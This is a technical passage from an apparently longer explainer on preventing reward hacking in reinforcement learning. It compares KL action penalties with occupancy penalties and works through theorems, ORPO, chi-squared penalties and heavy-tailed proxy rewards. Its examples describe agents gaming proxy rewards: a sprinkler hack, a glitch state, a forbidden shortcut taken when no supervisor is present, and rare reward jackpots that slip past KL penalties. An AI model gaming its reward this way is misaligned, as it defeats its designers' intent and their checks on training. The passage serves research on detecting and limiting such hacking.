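For a memoryless policy, the state-action occupancy is the state occupancy times the action probability, μ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). Write ν for the reference policy's occupancy. The logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies then splits into two parts:

log( μ(s, a) / ν(s, a) ) = log( μ(s) / ν(s) ) + log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

Averaging both sides over the trained policy's visits gives

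state-action occupancy KL = state occupancy KL + A.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the state-action occupancy KL is at least as large as the action KL. The two are equal when both policies spend the same share of time in every state.

There is also an upper limit, A / (1 − γ), which takes three steps to prove.

1. Compare the two policies' trajectory distributions up to the action at step t. The environment's factors cancel, so the KL divergence between them is K₀ + K₁ + … + Kₜ, where Kᵢ is the expected value of k(sᵢ) under the trained policy. This is the chain rule for KL divergence.
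2. Now discard everything except the last state and action. Discarding information never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two policies' distributions over (sₜ, aₜ) is at most the same sum.
3. An occupancy measure is an average of these distributions, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on step t. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two averages is at most the average of the divergences.

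The state-action occupancy KL is therefore at most

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ (K₀ + … + Kₜ) = Σᵢ γⁱ Kᵢ = A / (1 − γ).

The first equality holds because Kᵢ appears in every term from step i onward, and the weights of those terms sum to γⁱ. Intuitively, a change of action at one step can alter every later state, and a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

When γ = 0, the two limits are equal and the penalties are identical. The upper limit is exact when each state contains the whole path that led to it, as in text written by a language model.

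In the slip example, k(s1) is 0.0141, and k(s2) is 0 because the two policies act alike in s2. The trained policy spends half its time in s1, so the action KL is only 0.0071 nats (the unit for KL divergences computed with natural logarithms). Adding the state occupancy KL of 0.552 found earlier gives a state-action occupancy KL of 0.559, below the upper limit of 0.707. Nearly 99 percent of that total comes from the increase in time spent in s2, from 9 to 50 percent.

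A more drastic change adds little to the penalty. A policy that slips at once spends 99 percent of its time in s2. Its k(s1) is 6.9, but it is in s1 for only one step, which carries 1 percent of the weight, so its action KL is 0.069. If the reference policy instead makes a random mistake on 10 percent of its steps, a policy that stops making those mistakes has an action KL of 0.105. The action-distribution penalty is higher for removing the mistakes than for going straight to s2 and staying there forever. Laidlaw and colleagues use the similar example of a car on a cliff road, where one wrong turn of the wheel can send the car over the edge.

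The lower limit assumes that neither policy uses memory. In the hall with two rooms, the occupancy KL between the alternating agent and the coin-tossing agent is zero. But given the history, the alternating agent's choice is certain from the second trip onward, while the coin-tossing agent's is still random. Each of those choices contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the action KL is 0.34. An action-distribution penalty computed from the full history can therefore discourage a change in how the agent uses its memory even when an occupancy penalty on the original states stays at zero.

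### Similar doses, different patients

Laidlaw and colleagues raised the main objection to action-distribution penalties in a 2023 workshop paper, arguing that they ignore the "disproportionate impact that some actions have on the agent's state". Their later plots from the glucose simulator show an example. The trained policy's doses are close to the reference policy's, though it is more likely to give slightly less insulin because the proxy reward counts its cost. But its patients' glucose levels are typically far outside the healthy range.

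An invented example shows how small differences can have this effect. Suppose doses vary from step to step with a standard deviation of one unit, and the trained policy lowers the average dose by 0.1 units. If both policies' doses are normally distributed, the KL divergence for one dose is half the square of the shift, or 0.005 nats. After 1,000 independent doses, the patient has received 100 units less on average, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 units. The KL divergence between the two totals is 5 nats, a thousand times the figure for one dose. A real patient's body breaks insulin down, so the shortfall would not simply add up, but a policy that gives too little at every step never makes up for it.

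### Losing almost everything at almost no cost

The March 2024 version of Laidlaw and colleagues' paper turns the objection into a theorem. Choose any small numbers c₁ and δ and any large number c₂. There is then an environment with rewards between 0 and 1, and a reference policy in it, for which two things are true:

- Some policy has an action KL of at most c₁, yet its true return is at least 1 − δ below the reference policy's.
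- Every optimal policy has an action KL of at least c₂.

The proof uses two states, but this time s2 is the good one. The agent earns nothing in s1, where one action moves it permanently to s2. In s2 it can choose at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1 − δ/2. The reference policy leaves s1 with a small probability at each step and, once in s2, almost always picks the slightly lower reward. The bad policy never leaves s1.

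With c₁ = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and c₂ = 10, the construction sets the reference policy's chance of leaving at just under 1 percent per step and the discount factor at 0.9995. The reference policy leaves after about 100 steps on average, in runs that average about 2,000 steps, and its true return is 0.905. The table compares the bad policy and the optimal policy with the reference policy.

| | Never leaves s1 | Optimal policy |
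|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 1 |
| Action KL | 0.01 | 10.00 |
| State occupancy KL | 3.04 | 0.05 |
| State-action occupancy KL | 3.05 | 10.05 |

The action KL is a thousand times larger for the optimal policy than for the policy that earns nothing, so any action-distribution penalty strong enough to rule out that policy would also rule out the optimal one.

The first half of the theorem is a serious problem for action-distribution penalties. A policy that never leaves s1 differs from the reference policy by less than one percentage point in its action probabilities, yet the agent loses all its reward. The change is visible in the state occupancy, because the reference policy spends 95 percent of its time in s2.

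The second half is much less persuasive. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can earn 1 − δ less than the reference policy only if the reference policy already earns at least 1 − δ. The optimal policy can then improve on the reference policy by at most δ, so a designer loses almost nothing by giving up that improvement. A state-action occupancy penalty has the same difficulty, because the state-action occupancy KL is always at least as large as the action KL. In the table, the state-action occupancy KL is more than three times as large for the optimal policy as for the bad one. Only the state occupancy KL ranks the two policies correctly, because it does not depend on which reward the agent picks in s2.

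### The tomato grid world

The same version of the paper includes a drawing of the tomato grid world, a more familiar setting, where action KL ranks the policies in the wrong order. The hacking policy is closer to the reference policy than the desired policy is in action KL, but farther from it in occupancy.

This can happen because an agent needs to act differently from the reference policy on only a few squares to reach the sprinkler, and it crosses each of them once. If the reference policy would also stay at the sprinkler once there, k(s) is zero for the rest of the run, as in s2 of the slip example. An agent that waters more efficiently than the reference policy may act differently from it throughout its rounds, so its penalty keeps adding up.

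However, the order depends on the reference policy. If that policy would leave the sprinkler nine times out of ten, staying would add at least 2.3 nats to the action KL at every step, making it large for the hacking policy too. An action-distribution penalty therefore relies on the reference policy's behavior in states it hardly ever visits, where that behavior may not have been checked.

### No fixed penalty on actions is enough

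Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't solve the problem. The f-divergences, which include KL, chi-squared divergence and total variation, compare two distributions using the ratio of their probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues' revised paper proves that for any f-divergence penalty on action probabilities, and any positive correlation r below 1 between the proxy and the true reward, there is an environment in which a policy's proxy return rises by more than the penalty while its true return falls below the reference policy's. The result also covers penalties that transform the divergence, for example by taking its square root.

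The environment has four states. With r = 0.5, three-quarters of runs begin in a state where the true and proxy rewards agree and the agent's actions change nothing. Nearly all the other runs begin in a state worth 1 under the true reward and −1 under the proxy. From there, the agent can move permanently to a state worth −1 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy.

At γ = 0.99, the reference policy makes that move with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose training doubles the probability to 0.02. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.083 and the true return falls from 0 to −0.083, but the action KL is only 0.00033. The coefficient λ must be about 250 for the penalty to cancel the gain in proxy return. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the true return falls by about the same amount, but λ must be about 2,600. Any coefficient chosen in advance will be too small for some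 environment with a longer horizon (the typical length of a run, 1/(1 − γ)).

### Scaling the penalty to the horizon

In the theorem, the environment is chosen after the penalty is fixed, so the theorem doesn't rule out a penalty that grows with the horizon. The bound such a penalty needs comes from imitation learning. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves that the total variation between two policies' state-action occupancies is at most the average total variation between their action probabilities, divided by 1 − γ. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) contains an earlier version of the result. Both papers average over the expert's states, but the bound holds for any two policies, so we can swap their roles and average over the trained policy's states instead. We call this average T.

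This leads to a guarantee about the true reward. Let B be the difference between the largest and smallest values of R − R̃ over all states and actions. Because return is linear in occupancy,

J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R) ≥ J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃) − B T / (1 − γ).

If the proxy return rises by more than the last term, the true return must have risen too. In the four-state example at γ = 0.99, B is 4 and T is 0.00083, so the last term is 0.33. This is well above the 0.083 gain in proxy return, so a designer using this formula would not mistake the change for an improvement.

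However, B depends on the proxy's errors everywhere, including in states the reference policy never visits. A designer who cannot write down the true reward will rarely know how large those errors can be. The occupancy guarantee in the next section requires only the proxy's variance and its correlation with the true reward, both measured over the reference policy's visits. But that guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes reaches.

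The action KL can limit the damage as well. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Combined with the upper limit on the state-action occupancy KL, this means that for true rewards between 0 and 1, the true return can fall by at most

√( A / (2(1 − γ)) ).

To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the designer must keep the action KL below 0.0002 nats. The policy that stops making random mistakes on 10 percent of steps has an action KL about 500 times this limit. The corresponding limit on the state-action occupancy KL is 0.02 at every discount factor. The same policy exceeds that limit too, since its state-action occupancy KL is at least 0.105, but it may exceed it by a much smaller factor.

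Xu and colleagues derive a weaker bound from the action KL. For normalized returns, their bound grows linearly with the horizon, while the one above grows with the square root of the horizon. They call the linear dependence unavoidable in the worst case and support this with an example in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between an absorbing state with reward 1 per step and another with reward −1. The expert picks the good state 90 percent of the time and the imitator 85 percent. At γ = 0.99, the action KL is 0.00011 and the two returns differ by 0.099. Their bound permits a difference of 2.95, although no two policies can differ by more than 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The square-root bound, doubled because the range of rewards is twice as wide, gives 0.148. This bound stays near 0.148 at every discount factor, and the true difference stays near 0.099 when γ is close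 to 1, so their example supports the square-root dependence.

They also use their results to compare imitating an expert by copying its action probabilities with imitating it by matching its occupancy, as Ho and Ermon's method does. The bound for occupancy matching grows more slowly with the horizon, but they caution that this doesn't make it the better method overall, because the advantage depends on how closely the algorithm matches the occupancies in practice.

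### What an occupancy penalty costs

A program can compute an action-distribution penalty from two known probabilities, but it has to estimate the ratio of two occupancies, usually by running both policies and training a discriminator on their visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up to Laidlaw and colleagues' work, analyzes how much data this takes. It assumes that the discriminator's network can represent the true ratio. The error then depends on the network's complexity rather than on the number of possible states and actions, which would be impractically large. If the assumption fails, more data may not correct the estimate. An action-distribution penalty has sampling noise but no error of this kind.

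Neither penalty can distinguish improvement from hacking, and an alarm based on distance has the same limitation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained on automatically checked answers, notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Either penalty works only if the hacking policy is sufficiently farther from the reference policy than the desired policy is.

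We can make that condition exact. Let J be the proxy return and D the chosen divergence from the reference policy, with subscripts for the hacking policy (H), the desired policy (O) and the reference policy (F). Suppose the hacking policy has the highest proxy return and is also the farthest from the reference. The penalized objective then ranks the desired policy first only if

(J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O.

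When λ is below this range, the hacking policy scores highest on the penalized objective, and when λ is above it, the reference policy does. The range is empty if the hacking policy is closer to the reference than the desired policy is, as in the tomato drawing when we measure distance by action KL.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked this condition for occupancy penalties in four grid worlds. In each of ten training runs, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy that optimized the true reward. They estimated the occupancies from 1,000 rollouts and tested whether any λ would rank the true-reward policy first. They ran the test with two ways of adding randomness to the policies' choices, and with both KL and the square root of chi-squared divergence.

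In one environment, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present, a suitable λ existed in all ten runs under one kind of randomness and in four or five under the other. In a version of the tomato grid world, no suitable λ existed in any run with KL, and one existed in at most three of the ten runs with the square root of chi-squared. In a third environment, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no λ worked in any run with either measure.

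These failures are evidence that occupancy does not reliably separate hacking from improvement, especially when the best policy behaves very differently from the reference. But the test compares only three finished policies, and training with the penalty could still find another policy that earns more true reward than the reference without matching the best one. Opryshko and colleagues also did not run the same test on action-distribution penalties, so their results do not show that those penalties would do better.

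## Keeping a policy near a reference occupancy: the guarantee and the algorithm

An occupancy penalty works only with a suitable coefficient, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem that determines a safe value. The theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true return. A designer who knows the correlation between the proxy and true rewards can compute whether that bound is positive without seeing the true reward.

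### The guarantee

Write μ for the state-action occupancy of the trained policy π and ν for that of the reference policy. As before, σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the reference policy's visits, and r is their correlation there. Suppose that r is positive and that the trained policy never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. Then

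[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of μ from ν. The left side is the gain in true return, measured in standard deviations. The right side is the gain in proxy return, also in standard deviations, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference occupancy. If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, the true return must have risen.

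The proof starts by standardizing both rewards, subtracting each reward's mean over the reference policy's visits and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Under ν, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their product has mean r. Because return is linear in occupancy, the two standardized gains are Σ μZ and Σ μZ̃.

Now let D = Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under ν its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Since Σ νD is zero, we can subtract it freely:

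Σ μD = Σ (μ − ν)D = Σ (√ν D) · ((μ − ν)/√ν).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of √ν D add up to 1 − r², and those of (μ − ν)/√ν add up to Σ (μ − ν)²/ν, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². So Σ μD is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Since Σ μD equals the standardized proxy gain minus r times the standardized true gain, rearranging gives the theorem.

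The condition on visits comes from the division by √ν. A state-action pair that the reference policy never visits has no effect on r, so the true reward there could be anything, and no argument based on r can bound how much true reward a policy loses by visiting it.

### The training objective

A designer cannot compute the left side of the inequality but can train an agent to raise the right side. Multiplying the right side by rσ̃ and dropping the term that doesn't depend on π gives the objective:

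maximize J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²).

The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so its score is its proxy return. Any policy that scores higher than the reference policy also has a higher true return. A policy that scores lower may have a higher or lower true return. The coefficient falls as the proxy improves, from 0.87σ̃ at r = 0.5 to 0.44σ̃ at r = 0.9 and zero at r = 1.

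### Work, idle and glitch

An invented agent divides its time between working, idling and exploiting a glitch in its reward.

| State | Share of time under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Glitch | 0.01 | −1 | 5 |

Over the reference policy's visits, the true reward has mean 0.59 and standard deviation 0.512, and the proxy has mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.654. The covariance is 0.1665, so r = 0.1665/(0.512 × 0.654) ≈ 0.50 and λ ≈ 0.57. We can compare the reference policy with two alternatives, an honest policy that works more and idles less, and a hacking policy that spends most of its time in the glitch.

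| Policy | Work, idle, glitch | True return | Proxy return | √χ² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Honest | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Hacking | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | −0.70 | 4.10 | 7.94 | −0.40 |

The penalty blocks the hack. The hacking policy earns six times the reference policy's proxy return, but loses 4.50 to the penalty for its divergence. The penalty also blocks the honest policy, which gains 0.20 in proxy return and loses 0.23 to the penalty. The theorem guarantees only that the honest policy's true return falls by no more than 0.05, but it actually rises by 0.20.

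This happens because the theorem has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation. A reward of 0 for working, 1 for idling and 23 for the glitch also has a correlation of about 0.50 with the proxy. If that were the true reward, replacing idleness with work would do harm. Any sensible designer knows that it isn't, but the objective has no way to use this knowledge. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains directly against the worst such reward, an alternative that the next section covers.)

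The honest policy would rank first of the three with a coefficient between 0.43 and 0.49. The theorem gives no reason to choose a value in that range, and no such range existed in many of the grid worlds that Opryshko and colleagues tested.

### When the bound can be positive

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the proxy alone shows that the standardized proxy gain is never more than √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that the guaranteed gain is at most

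((1 − √(1 − r²)) / r) · √χ².

The fraction is about 0.05 at r = 0.1, 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. The factor of 1/r in the theorem might suggest that a worse proxy gives a stronger guarantee, but this limit shows the opposite. (Their text describes the bound as decreasing in r, which must be a slip, because the fraction in their own lemma increases.)

To reach the limit, the agent must change its occupancy in proportion to the standardized proxy:

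μ = ν(1 + εZ̃), for a small positive ε.

Under this tilt, the standardized proxy gain and √χ² both equal ε, so the bound is positive for every positive r. The true return rises by exactly rσε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent in the example works 63.2 percent of the time, idles 35.1 percent and spends 1.7 percent in the glitch. Its score rises from 0.650 to 0.659 and its true return from 0.590 to 0.615. The tilt slightly raises the time in the glitch because the proxy reward there is far above average. The true return still rises because the extra work adds more to it than the extra time in the glitch subtracts.

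Along any fixed direction, the proxy gain and √χ² both grow in proportion to the size of the change, so if a small tilt raises the score, a larger one raises it more, until some state's share reaches zero. If the agent can divide its time freely, the policy with the highest score works 90.6 percent of the time, never idles and spends 9.4 percent in the glitch. Its true return is 0.81, above the reference policy's 0.59. But a policy that worked 99 percent of the time and left the glitch at 1 percent would have a true return of 0.98, and its score is only 0.59, below the reference policy's score. Maximizing the objective avoids reward hacking in the sense that the true return doesn't fall below the reference policy's, but here it trains the agent to exploit the glitch about nine times as often as the reference policy does.

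We can see geometrically which changes pass the test by treating the relative change in occupancy, μ/ν − 1, and the two standardized rewards as vectors, with each state weighted by ν. The cosine of the angle φ between the change and the proxy is the standardized proxy gain divided by √χ², and the cosine of the angle θ between the two rewards is r. The bound is positive exactly when φ + θ is below 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule uses the same condition but measures angles differently. In the example, θ is 60 degrees, so φ must be below 30 degrees. φ is 42 degrees for the honest policy, 48 for the hacking policy and zero for the tilt.

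The flow constraints can make the tilt impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, without visiting anything new, but no policy has a positive bound. In their environment for r = 0.5, each run lasts one step. In a third of runs, the agent has no influence and receives 0 under the true reward and −1 under the proxy. In the rest, it picks between an action worth 1 under both rewards and an action worth −1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The reference policy picks each action half the time.

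Always picking the better action raises the true return from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy return from 0 to 0.33. But the tilt would also require fewer runs of the kind the agent cannot influence. The agent's only available improvement is at an angle of 60 degrees to the proxy, and the limit is 30, so the objective keeps the agent at the reference policy.

They also state that for every r there is an environment where the bound can be positive and maximizing it maximizes the true return. The environment in their proof works only for r above one half, because the calculation omits a factor of two in the chi-squared divergence. The claim is still correct, and a simpler environment proves it. In this environment, the agent chooses between a good and a bad action, on which the two rewards agree, and influences nothing else. Elsewhere the proxy is constant while the true reward varies. Every shift toward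 the good action is then a tilt, and r can take any value, depending on how much the true reward varies elsewhere.

Together, the two results suggest that the kind of error in the proxy matters as much as the correlation. If the errors are in places the agent cannot affect, they lower r without creating an opportunity to hack. The penalty is then stronger than necessary, because r does not distinguish these errors from ones the agent can exploit.

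### Setting the coefficient without knowing r

The theorem's coefficient depends on r, and r depends on the true reward, which the designer does not have. Overestimating r is dangerous. If the designer of the work-idle-glitch agent assumed r = 0.9, λ would be 0.28, and the hacking policy would score 1.84 against the reference policy's 0.65.

Assuming the worst about the proxy is safe, but it rules out any improvement over the reference policy. As r approaches zero, λ approaches σ̃, and at λ = σ̃ no policy can score higher than the reference policy, because the standardized proxy gain never exceeds √χ². The designer therefore has to assume something about the proxy's quality to get any improvement.

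Another option is to have people rate a sample of the reference policy's visits and estimate r from their ratings. The sample may easily miss the states that matter. With 100 independent visits, there is a 37 percent chance that none is to the glitch. The estimated correlation would then be 1, because the two rewards are identical in the other two states, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

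Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients, mostly from σ̃ down to 0.01σ̃, and reported the best result under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* likewise used the true reward to choose the divergence and coefficient for its occupancy-penalty baselines. These results show how well a penalty can work with a good coefficient, but a designer who has to choose one without access to the true reward should expect to do worse.

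### Why chi-squared punishes rare states more

Let d be the logarithm of μ/ν at a state-action pair, which is large when the trained policy visits that pair far more often than the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues write both divergences as averages over the trained policy's visits. Apart from constants, they average d + e⁻ᵈ for KL divergence and eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ for chi-squared divergence. The table gives the value of each expression for a single visit, with constants chosen so that it is zero when the two policies visit the pair equally often.

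| Occupancy relative to the reference policy | KL cost per visit | Chi-squared cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 98 |
| 1,000 times | 5.9 | 998 |

A further tenfold increase in how often the policy visits a rare state adds only 2.3 to the per-visit KL penalty but multiplies the per-visit chi-squared penalty by about ten.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. Suppose again that the agent can divide its time freely. With a KL penalty, the best occupancy is proportional to ν exp(R̃/λ), which is exponential in the proxy reward. With a penalty of λ times half the chi-squared divergence, without the square root, the best occupancy is ν(1 + (R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃))/λ), as long as no share would become negative. This is the same tilt as before, and it is linear in the proxy reward. Halving the divergence makes the two penalties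 nearly equal for small changes, so using the same λ for both gives a fair comparison. At λ = 1, the results are very different.

| Penalty | Work | Idle | Glitch | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 81% | 14% | 5% | 0.76 |
| KL | 47% | 11% | 42% | 0.04 |

The glitch has a proxy reward of 5, so the KL solution multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling the shares to add up to 1. The chi-squared solution multiplies it by 5.35. Even with λ = 2, the KL solution has a true return of 0.58, just below the reference policy's.

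### Heavy-tailed errors

The case against KL is strongest when a proxy can be very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider proxy rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

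The construction raises the total probability of values above a large threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Those values are all at least t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

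Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, a policy that reaches rewards above 1,000 in 1 percent of runs gains about 15 on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. With t = 1,000,000, it needs such rewards in only one run in 100,000. The average gain is still about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and nearly all of the policy's runs look exactly like the reference policy's.

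Kwa and colleagues extend the result to policies in environments like text generation, where each action has one possible outcome and the return depends only on the final state. They note that the weakness comes from KL divergence itself, so it also affects KL penalties on occupancy. If the true reward has light tails, these policies gain almost no true return, because a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed quantity. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, since the penalty still prevents a large loss of true return even though the training achieves almost nothing.

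A chi-squared penalty closes this loophole in the example. The divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the jackpot gets rarer. In general, the gain in proxy return cannot exceed σ̃√χ², but this limit is useful only if σ̃ is finite. If the chance of a reward above t were 1/t¹·⁵, the mean would be finite but the variance would not, and the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero as well. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem does not apply there because the correlation is undefined.

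Kwa and colleagues tested whether real proxies have heavy tails by examining two reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The rewards for the written responses looked roughly normal, which is a light-tailed distribution, but the same model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found in 1 percent of its responses would incur more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by about 0.02. Both models are small by current standards, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors.

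The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. An agent that learns by trial and error has to receive a huge reward before training can reinforce the behavior that earned it, and a reward that large would stand out in the training logs. This is a good reply for ordinary training, as long as someone checks the logs for outliers. It is weaker for an agent that can work out where the huge rewards are without having received one.

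Kwa and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, bounding the reward. This has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. For most trained reward models, however, the drawback seems small.

### Chi-squared penalties for preference data

The argument for chi-squared does not depend on heavy tails. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same divergence for a problem in which rewards are bounded but data are limited. A language model learns from a fixed set of response pairs, each labeled with the response that people preferred. The reference model wrote all the responses, so the data contain little information about responses it would rarely write.

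A common method for such data is direct preference optimization (DPO). It skips the separate reward model and treats β log z as the reward of a response, where z is the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Training adjusts the model so that preferred responses have higher implied rewards. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues' variant, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, which corresponds to penalizing the sum of KL and half the chi-squared divergence, and clips extreme values.

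The extra z limits how much training can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R_max/β) times as likely as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R_max/β. When R_max/β is 10, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11. The KL term remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the implied reward fails. The KL term's weight can be arbitrarily small without changing the guarantee.

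χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as a target policy if it has a number of labeled pairs proportional to 1 + χ², where χ² is the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if the target stays close to the reference. χPO's guarantee holds because, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, chi-squared divergence limits how much more a reward model's average squared error can matter when the policy changes.

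There are two reasons not to read this as a general solution to reward hacking. First, Huang and colleagues assume that the labels come from the true reward, with random noise, and that the model can represent the best policy. A consistent bias in people's judgments would violate the first assumption, and more data would not remove the bias. Second, they treat each response as a single action, so their method does not have to handle small changes in action probabilities that add up over many steps.

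### The ORPO algorithm

Long runs require a penalty on occupancy itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm for applying one is Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Odds ratio preference optimization, an unrelated method for training language models, has the same acronym. It learns from preferred and rejected responses and uses neither a reference policy nor occupancy measures.

ORPO repeats five steps:

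1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the same number of rollouts from each.
2. Train a discriminator, a network that assigns a number d(s, a) to each state and action, to minimize the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) over the current policy's visits plus the average of log(1 + eᵈ) over the reference policy's visits.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the current policy's visits.
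4. Replace the proxy reward at each recorded step with R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²)(eᵈ − 1).
5. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities.

At a single state-action pair, the discriminator's loss is μ log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ν log(1 + eᵈ). Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives eᵈ = μ/ν. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore outputs the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, even though neither occupancy is known.

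The adjusted reward comes from the slope of the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is Σ μ²/ν − 1, so a small increase in μ(s, a) raises it at a rate of 2μ/ν. Its square root rises at that rate divided by 2√χ², or (μ/ν)/√χ². Multiplying by λ gives the penalty per visit. Subtracting 1 from the ratio adds the same constant to every reward, which does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends.

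In the work-idle-glitch example, the hacking policy visits the glitch 80 times as often as the reference policy, and λ/√χ² is 0.071. The adjusted reward for the glitch is therefore 5 − 0.071 × 79 ≈ −0.64. The adjusted reward is 1.06 for working and 0.05 for idling, so the next update moves the agent from the glitch toward work. The honest policy gets no penalty for the glitch because it visits it as often as the reference policy does. Its adjusted reward for the glitch is the full 5, compared with 0.54 for working. Training moves the agent toward the glitch until the two adjusted rewards are equal, which happens at the 9.4 percent found above.

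The penalty changes with the policy, so the discriminator needs retraining in every round. An outdated discriminator would keep penalizing states the agent has left and would miss the ones it has just discovered. To use KL divergence instead, the designer replaces the penalty in step 4 with λd. For single responses from a language model, the program can compute the ratio z directly without a discriminator, so Laidlaw and colleagues add λ(z + 1/z − 2) to the training loss.

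### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator in the glucose simulator by comparing its output with the exact log ratio of two state occupancies, and found a close match. But the trained policy in the comparison came from ORPO, so it had already learned to stay near the reference policy. The estimate is hardest to get right for a policy that visits states the reference policy never visits, because the correct output for those states is infinite.

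Exponentiating the discriminator's output magnifies its errors, and two adjustments keep training stable. One is to leave out the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when estimating χ². This can remove the rare, extreme visits that matter most, but the χ² estimate is in the denominator of the penalty, so underestimating it makes the penalty stronger.

The other adjustment, a limit on the penalty at each step, is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The limit was so high in the glucose simulator that it had no practical effect, but in the pandemic simulator it was 0.1, only slightly more than the proxy's standard deviation of 0.08. Under the theorem, entering a state that the reference policy never visits carries an infinite penalty. With this limit, the penalty is at most 0.1 per step, and a large enough proxy reward would outweigh it.

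The penalty can also be unreliable at the start of training when the agent begins as a copy of the reference policy. χ² is then close to zero, so the penalty is one small, noisy number divided by another, and early updates may reflect the discriminator's errors more than real changes in occupancy.

### Penalizing state occupancy only

If both rewards depend only on the state, the same proof works with state occupancies in place of state-action occupancies, and the discriminator takes only the state as input. This version can give a stronger guarantee, because ignoring actions never increases the divergence. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random between two actions with identical effects, and the trained policy always chooses the first. The state χ² is 0, but the state-action χ² is 1, which at r = 0.5 gives the agent a penalty of 0.87σ̃ for a change that has no effect.

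The state-only theorem applies only when the rewards depend on the state alone. The proxy in the glucose simulator includes the cost of insulin, which depends on the dose, so the theorem does not cover it unless the state also records the dose. Without that record, a policy could change its doses in ways that alter the proxy return but not the state occupancy, and the penalty would not change.

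## How well occupancy penalties work in experiments

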